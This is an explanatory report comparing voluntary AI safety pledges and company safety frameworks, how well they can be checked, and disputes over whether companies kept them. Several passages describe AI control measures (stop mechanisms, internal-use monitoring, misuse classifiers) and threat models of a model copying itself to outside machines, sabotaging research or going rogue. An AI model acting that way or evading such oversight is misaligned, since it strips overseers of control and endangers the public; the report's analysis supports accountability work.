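# Shared risk definitions and compliance standards for voluntary AI safety commitments

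## What have AI companies promised, and when can a promise be checked?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make, without being legally required to, about how they will build, test and release their models. Companies have signed four prominent ones since 2023: a set of commitments to the White House in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) in September 2026, and the Paris Call for AI safety and security (the Paris Call) in November 2026. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because of fears that such a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or could itself break into computer systems it was never told to access.

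Even when outsiders can't check a promise, people inside the company can use it to settle arguments, and employees can hold their managers to it. But a government or customer that wants to rely on the promise has to find out whether the company kept it, and whether they can depends a good deal on the wording. Older industries have had to solve the same problem, and the vocabulary they use is fairly simple.

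### Two promises about a tank of compressed air

Suppose a garage keeps a steel tank of compressed air, which could burst, and the owner hangs up a sign reading "This tank is safe." The owner of another garage with the same kind of tank promises that its relief valve, which lets air out when the pressure gets too high, will open at 10 bar, give or take 0.3. The owner also promises that every year an inspector from an accredited firm will test the valve and leave a dated certificate. If the valve fails the test, the tank will stay empty until a mechanic replaces the valve.

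A *harm* is an injury or loss to people, property, institutions or the environment, such as a mechanic losing an eye when a tank of compressed air bursts. A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, in this case the compressed air. In AI, the hazard is usually something a model can do or tends to do, such as finding flaws in other people's software. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, so the same tank carries a larger risk in a crowded workshop than in an empty field. A *severity class* is a named band of harm with stated limits. For example, "catastrophic" could mean ten or more deaths.

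The relief valve is a *safeguard*, a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or limit a harm. The 10 bar is a *threshold*, set on pressure rather than on risk itself. A *risk threshold* would be a limit such as "no more than one burst per million tanks per year", with a duty to stop or change the activity above that level. A gauge can't measure that risk, so pressure serves as a stand-in, which works because engineers know how pressure relates to bursting. AI companies mostly use a stand-in too, the *capability threshold*, which is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. The link between a model's ability and an eventual harm is much less well understood than the link between pressure and bursting.

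The 10 bar figure and the test procedure can both come from a *technical standard*, a published document of requirements or methods that a recognised body has agreed. *Conformity assessment* means any procedure for showing that a thing meets stated requirements, including the owner's own check. An *audit* is a narrower procedure in which someone examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a finding. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

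The valve promise is checkable because it has six things that the sign lacks:

1. A defined term. Owner and inspector mean the same thing by "relief valve" and by "open".
2. A criterion, the level that separates a pass from a fail: between 9.7 and 10.3 bar.
3. A measurement. There is a gauge and a procedure, and two inspectors who follow it should get about the same number.
4. Evidence, here a dated certificate that a person who missed the test can still read.
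5. Someone who judges, and who isn't the owner.
6. A consequence. The tank stays empty.

If any one of these is missing, the promise is weaker, and the weakness depends on which one it is. Without a criterion, the inspector can record a pressure but can't fail anyone. The neighbours have only the owner's word that the inspector came if there is no certificate.

A vague promise can have advantages over a checkable one. A sign reading "Safe" on a pressure tank covers rust, while a promise that the valve will open at 10 bar covers only the valve, and a rusty tank can split at 6 bar even if the valve works perfectly. An owner who has to pass a valve test may also look after the valve and neglect the steel. And if engineers did not yet know at what pressure tanks burst, a figure of 10 bar would give false comfort, while a vague promise would at least be honest. So a checkable promise is not automatically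 a good one, and people who sign a broad pledge early on are not necessarily trying to avoid accountability.

### The four pledges side by side

| Pledge | Date | Signatories | Risks named | Terms left undefined | Who judges compliance | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; in September 2023 Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI; in July 2024 Apple | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; models that control physical systems or copy themselves; bias and other societal risks | "Significant" release, "more powerful", "societal risks" | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
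| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI; others joined later | "Severe risks", with no list | "Severe", "intolerable", "adequately mitigated" | Each company, with outsiders where it sees fit | Nothing stated for breaking the pledge |
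| The Accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI; President Trump also signed | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats; models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways | "Frontier models", "robust", "alignment", "as intended", "independent" | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee, with no common auditor | The company fixes the issue; no penalty |
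| The Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom (list of 10 November 2026) | Misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; growing autonomy, misalignment, loss of control | "Rigorous" standards, "serious" incidents, "systemic risks", "proportionate" | National authorities and independent evaluators, none of them named | Nothing stated |

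### Washington in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

The 2023 commitments grew out of meetings between the White House and AI companies. In May of that year, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the companies then asked for another session on cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023). The document that followed in July contained eight promises. Outsiders can check at least one of them online. Each company promised to publish a report with every significant new release, describing what the model can do and where it falls short, though the company decides which releases are significant.

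Most of the other promises require more trust. The companies undertook to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, but they did not state what result would stop a release. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the text listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as the reference point. That comes closer to a defined term than most AI pledges do, but the drafters did not say how to decide whether one model is "more powerful" than another.

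Help with measurement came a year later. When Apple joined in July 2024, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) listed new guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, on how developers can keep their models from being misused, and final frameworks on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. These were guidance, and the 2023 commitments did not make any of them a test of compliance. The companies had meant their promises to last only until regulation covered much the same ground.

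The Seoul commitments of May 2024 took a different approach and are, in one respect, the most demanding of the four. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the AI summit in France in February 2025. The framework had to set out which model risks the company tracks and what it does at each level of risk. It also had to contain thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced it. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

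The Seoul commitments call for a risk threshold and a consequence for crossing it, but each company sets its own threshold. The signatories were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate", and each company was to assess for itself whether the remaining risk stayed below its threshold. This is still better than having no threshold, because a company that states a specific one gives outsiders something definite to object to. Anyone could check whether a company had published its safety framework by the agreed date, but it is harder to check whether companies then followed their frameworks.

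### The Accord

Six executives signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page agreement cannot be enforced in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

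The page describes four layers of control, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. First, a company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers want) in training and in use. Second, it has an internal team make sure those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone below it and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

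The Accord is a real improvement on the 2023 White House text, which named nobody to judge compliance, because it has three candidates for that role. However, both the internal team and the outside auditor are to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a tank bursts at 15 bar and its owner intended the relief valve to open at 20, an auditor could honestly confirm that the valve operates as intended, but the tank would be no safer. The auditor needs an outside criterion to fail a company on anything more than its own design, and the Accord does not contain one. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. The companies promised to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, and the text leaves room for later laws. Zuckerberg called the agreement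 a starting point for industry-wide standards, which seems a fair description.

The terminology was also changing. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Business Standard reported that officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. The six companies had therefore signed a document whose title used a term the government had not yet defined. The lack of a definition for "frontier models" is probably more damaging in practice, because that phrase determines which models the controls apply to.

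### The December deadlines

In early October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The group started work later that month and told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December its members met the Accord's signatories and attached dates to the page. (The White House now listed SpaceX where the September reports had xAI.) CNA (2026) carried the terms, and the verbs differ from one item to the next:

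- The companies *agreed* that by 31 December 2026 each would have a team of its own and an outside auditor in place, both with the job of watching over the safety of its models.
- They *agreed* to announce, by the same day, a process for putting internal controls in place. These controls are to monitor alignment in critical areas and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
- They *committed* to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.
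- Each company *will aim to* have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance with the Accord.

As of 4 December 2026 none of these dates had arrived. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which called the Accord "nonbinding" but said the meeting "adds heft" to it. Both can be true, because even a nonbinding promise to hire an auditor can be checked once it has a deadline, in this case New Year's Eve, provided that the companies disclose whom they hired.

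The board review is the most weakly worded item, but it is arguably the most important for checking, because the committee is the only body in the December terms assigned to review compliance with the Accord as a whole. Each company said only that it would aim for its committee to meet by 31 January, so a company that misses the date will not have broken its promise.

It is also odd that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria, and in January 2027 an auditor may have a contract and access to the company's systems but no criteria to apply. This could help if the auditors use the month to tell companies which draft standards they could test. It could also mean that the first audits only describe what each company already does.

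CNA's report gives the wording of the January item as "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Six companies could meet that with six different documents, none of which would be a technical standard in the sense that applies to relief valves, because no recognised body would have agreed it. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, described the item as "minimum standards for AI oversight", which leaves out the word "internal" and sounds like a rule for the whole industry.

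A small example from the same meeting shows why severity classes matter. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but without agreed limits for "immediate" or "widespread", a reader can't tell whether it rules out a threat next year or a threat to one bank.

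### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Published lists of its signatories differ. The latest official list, dated 10 November, has nine governments and nine companies (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies on the same day, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI.

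The signatories promise more on common standards than the signatories of any earlier pledge did. Policymakers, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies". The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare models, and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and stress-test results. They also see value in aligning how they classify incidents. If all of this happened, it would supply much of the definition, measurement and evidence that the other three pledges lack. The text gives no date for any of it and does not name a body to write the standards.

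Two passages are in tension over who judges compliance. In the first, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. This is about as firm as a voluntary text gets. In the developers' own undertakings, a few paragraphs later, the companies say they will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changed nothing could plausibly argue that it had complied with the second passage. It could also comply with the first wherever no authority has yet set or recognised a standard.

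In their most concrete promise, developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can stop their models, including during training and internal use. An inspector could check this by asking for a demonstration, although the signatories did not say how quickly a model should stop. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several signatories release such models. The developers acknowledge part of this problem, the risk that people remove safeguards from open-weight models, but they offer no remedy for it.

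CeSIA, a French AI safety group, has said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reported under a subheading that mentions "no shared risk limits". The text of the declaration, also published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), supports this criticism. It sets no level of risk or model ability above which every signatory must stop or add safeguards. The Seoul signatories had at least promised that each company would set such limits for itself, but the Paris text mentions the Seoul commitments only as groundwork. The drafters could reply that common methods have to come first because a limit is of little use without an agreed way to measure. That order is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the declaration included a date.

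Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. They have promised twice within six weeks to help write common standards, each time with different partners, and neither group of signatories has agreed to use the other's definitions.

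## Have the companies kept their promises, and why is that hard to say?

The Accord's first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026 and the Paris Call sets none, so only the two older pledges have much of a record to examine. The record is fairly clear on one promise: the companies that signed at Seoul said they would publish a safety framework by February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, counted twelve companies that had published one and named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. (IBM and Samsung also signed, but appear on neither list.) The six broke their promise on almost any reading of it, and the researchers could establish this without inside access.

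Most of the other promises are much harder to judge. Three groups have scored the companies, but they measured different things, and none of them could see much of what happens inside a company. OpenAI got 83% from one group, 33% from another and a C from the third.

### Thirty questions about the White House commitments

The 83% comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the original wording of the eight commitments of 2023 to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. These include whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it takes steps to protect children. The researchers scored all 16 signatories only on what the companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and model cards (short documents that describe a model's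 uses, tests and limits). They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company got a point for each indicator that its documents were enough to show it had met.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with four points, or 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged about 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the promises. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

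Companies scored highest on watermarking, meaning marks or records that let people recognise AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. But half the companies make no models that generate sound or images, and most of these got full marks even though they could not have broken the promise. The eight companies that do make such models averaged about 84%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, a model's trained parameters, with eleven scoring zero. The paper reports the average for this area as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only 17% fits the other figures, because with eleven zeros and no company above 66.7%, the average can't be higher than about 21%.

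A company that scored zero here may still have protected its model weights. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they never promised to publish evidence of what they did. The average of 53% therefore means that the researchers found public evidence for about half the items, not that the companies kept about half their promises. Their actual conduct could be better or worse than the average suggests.

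### One clause, two scores

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who said yes at random 53% of the time would agree on about half. The whole team discussed the other 117 judgements until it settled on a score for each. The team names the ambiguous wording of the commitments as "a core source of initial disagreement", along with the uneven level of detail in the companies' documents.

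In an invented example, a company called Larkspur promises "external red-teaming" of its models. Before a launch, it pays six freelance security experts to attack the new model for two weeks. Larkspur's staff write the list of things to try, and the company decides which results to publish.

One scorer takes "external" to mean people who are not employees, and gives Larkspur a 1. The other reasons that companies bring in outsiders so that the company doesn't control what they look for, and gives it a 0. Both readings are fair. The choice between them changes Larkspur's total by 3.3 points, which is the gap between IBM and Nvidia in the real study. The two real scorers disagreed at a rate of about seven in 30 indicators. If seven of Larkspur's 30 indicators were open to this kind of doubt, scoring all seven 0 instead of 1 would change its total by 23 points.

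The White House had also changed which models the commitments covered between the first and second rounds of signatures. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any the industry had released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing better models without the first version applying, but the second would apply each time it released a model more powerful than its previous best.

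Some clauses were so broad that the researchers had to decide what counted as meeting them. The companies had agreed to "commit generally" to several aims, including protecting children. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against the same aim. That rule was at least consistent, but a stricter scorer could reasonably have given Meta a zero.

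### Scoring "may" against "will"

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI its 33%. They looked only at the twelve published safety frameworks and at what each one commits its company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight:

- Risk identification covers how the company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements trigger action.
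- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring of whether they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These scores are low, but they don't measure whether the companies kept their promises. The researchers took their criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. No company had promised to meet it, so Cohere could score 8% and still follow its own framework fully.

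The scores are more useful for showing what the companies could have written. A company that copied the best text any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This weakens the excuse that firmer commitments are impossible, though a smaller developer may find it easier to publish an ambitious text because fewer people press it to act on it. G42 of the United Arab Emirates came third with 24%, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

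Stelling and colleagues scored phrases such as "we may consider" lower than "we will". Two companies revised their frameworks during the study and lost points for weakening their wording. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it had written that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind first promised to update its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) in response to tests and new threat models, but later wrote that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary".

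The word "may" makes a promise almost impossible to check. If xAI says it "may" notify the police, for example, it keeps its word even if it doesn't notify them. Companies do have a reason to avoid "will", because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a company that writes "will" could commit itself to a useless one.

Even a perfect score would not show that a company follows its framework. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers acknowledge this limit of their method, since they score the text of a framework and not the company's conduct. They also score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company that sets a capability threshold far too high can score as high as one that sets it sensibly.

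### The 2026 grades

The C, the most recent of the three marks, comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey.

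The table puts the three scorings side by side. A dash means that the group did not score that company.

| Company | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Text of the safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, evidence to June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
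| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | – | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | – | No framework | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three columns, so their lead doesn't depend on one group's method. They may lead partly because they publish more, since the results depend on what companies choose to publish. Lower down, the order varies with what each group measured. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind clearly ahead (2.01 against 1.32 on a scale where an A is 4) because its experts also counted things like safety research and testing.

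Compared with the previous edition (winter 2025), OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta rose from D to D+. xAI's lower grade may be partly due to its not returning the survey, which had not happened before. The Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full safety framework well over a year after the Seoul deadline.

An index grade doesn't show whether a company kept its promises either. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, though no company had pledged to endorse it. The Future of Life Institute also admits that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its scorers see only what companies say publicly and the evidence they choose to release. Outsiders can't see whether staff ran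 a promised test properly, or what a manager did when the result was bad.

### Three words in OpenAI's framework

The trouble with wording is clearest when someone accuses a company of breaking a specific promise. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the matching safeguards against misuse by customers.

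The dispute was about a different danger, that the model itself might misbehave while OpenAI's own staff were using it. If it did, a model that is good at breaking into computers could copy itself to an outside machine or sabotage research. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against this in some circumstances. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating was enough to trigger this requirement and that OpenAI had apparently gone ahead without the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

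The accusation mattered more than it would have a few months earlier. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI had chosen its framework's wording voluntarily, but it could now be fined for not following it.

OpenAI had given its answer on the day of the release, in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal use of a High-rated model required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson told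 Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

This reading makes practical sense, because a model that can break into a system but can't stay on task for more than ten minutes is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage. OpenAI also pointed out the ambiguity before the complaint. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

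OpenAI's own system card contains some of the best evidence for the critics. The company concedes that it has no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. It also reports that CAISI, a US government testing centre, saw the model make meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks even after tens of hours of analysis. Whether that counts as long-range autonomy depends on the definition and on how much CAISI's experts steered the model. OpenAI also writes that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks call for.

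So the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what the clause means. If the critics read it correctly, OpenAI's system card comes close to proving the breach. OpenAI reads the clause as applying only to a model with a particular ability, which nobody can yet measure well. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A similar argument followed in July 2026 over "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI must put safeguards in place before continuing development. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin said "it looks awfully like" a model in use inside OpenAI had met the criteria, and asked whether the company disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework supported Calvin. But under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory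 Group assesses the level and the company's leadership makes the final decision, so outsiders can only argue from the text.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to tie levels of model ability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which was slightly softer: the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

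Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause regardless of what others do. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification for the change is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so if it paused alone, it would fall behind and do little to make the world safer.

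The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted the same day on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a more personal defence, and its author says the views are not Anthropic's. It argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the author admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, supports the claim about the warning. In it, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

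In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited the policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but concluded that Anthropic was now "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers pointed to an earlier description of such commitments, which included the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". One reader granted that this does not explicitly promise to pause alone, but thought it would be strange to add an unstated exception for cases where other companies continue.

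Anthropic did not break its policy by revising it, because the policy allowed revision, so the defenders seem right about the text. The critics also seem right about the impression it left. Someone who had relied on the pledge, for example by taking a job at the company, lost something real in February 2026 and has less reason to rely on the next pledge.

Anthropic explained its changes at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which changed their frameworks without clear justification. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at a substantial speed-up of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024, and later removed both the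 number and the dates. It also allowed itself to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors were already doing. These companies may have learned that the old figures were badly chosen, but without clear reasons, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or the companies retreated from their commitments.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

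The Seoul commitments make this more awkward because the companies made them jointly and in front of governments, and the promise to hold back a model that is too risky has no exception for when a competitor goes ahead with one. However, a company that sets its own risk threshold can change it without breaking the letter of the pledge.

In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. They would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. As the Future of Life Institute points out, the companies have not defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

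## Do the companies and the law mean the same thing by a dangerous model?

Companies and legislators agree fairly well that a model is dangerous if it could help a beginner make a known biological or chemical weapon. They agree much less about novel weapons, cyber attacks and AI that does AI research. They can also use the same word to mean very different things. In a California statute, "catastrophic" means 51 people killed or seriously injured, while in Anthropic's safety framework it means something like a threat to human survival.

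The frameworks also differ in age. OpenAI's dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, but no successor seems to have appeared by early December. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, the last numbered 3.4.

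### A beginner and a known weapon

Suppose testers find that a new model substantially helps someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known biological agent. The developer has to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, what to do.

OpenAI would probably rate the model "High", the lower of the two levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High in biology when it gives a "novice" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI could keep developing the model under tighter security, but would need strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

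The finding might not be enough to meet Anthropic's matching threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets that threshold at significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that have serious potential for catastrophic damage. (*CB Threat Models* explains that Anthropic labels this CB-1.) The testers looked only at production, so Anthropic would still have to judge whether the model also helps with deployment and whether this agent could cause a catastrophe.

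If Anthropic decided the model had reached CB-1, it would apply its "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. Anthropic expects these to keep individuals and small teams from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

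Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, set the threshold at the point where a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the company would have to estimate harm as well as help. Resources are not the same as training, since two graduates may have very different amounts of money and equipment. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger security and a reviewed safety case before release. The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this addition but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

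Meta and xAI have used different kinds of test altogether. Meta's February 2025 framework started from a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a model helped significantly towards one of them without making the whole scenario possible, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. If a model uniquely made the whole scenario possible and no safeguard could prevent that, Meta would stop development.

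xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on what the finished product does: it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Under that rule, the testers' finding about the model's ability would not settle anything, because a capable model passes if it refuses often enough. The rule is unusually easy to check. But at a rate of exactly 1 in 20, a user who tried 20 times would get at least one answer about 64% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

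So the same finding would lead OpenAI to hold the release until its misuse safeguards were ready, Anthropic to ask two more questions, Google DeepMind to estimate expected harm, and xAI to count refusals.

### What a model's help is compared with

The baseline can matter as much as the threshold. In a hypothetical test, 100 science graduates attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Five succeed with the tools of 2021, ten with the best AI models of 2023, and twenty with the new model.

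A developer could honestly report that the new model has quadrupled the success rate compared with 2021, or that it has only doubled it compared with 2023. If a competitor's model already on sale gets 18 graduates through, the developer could also honestly report that the new one adds just two.

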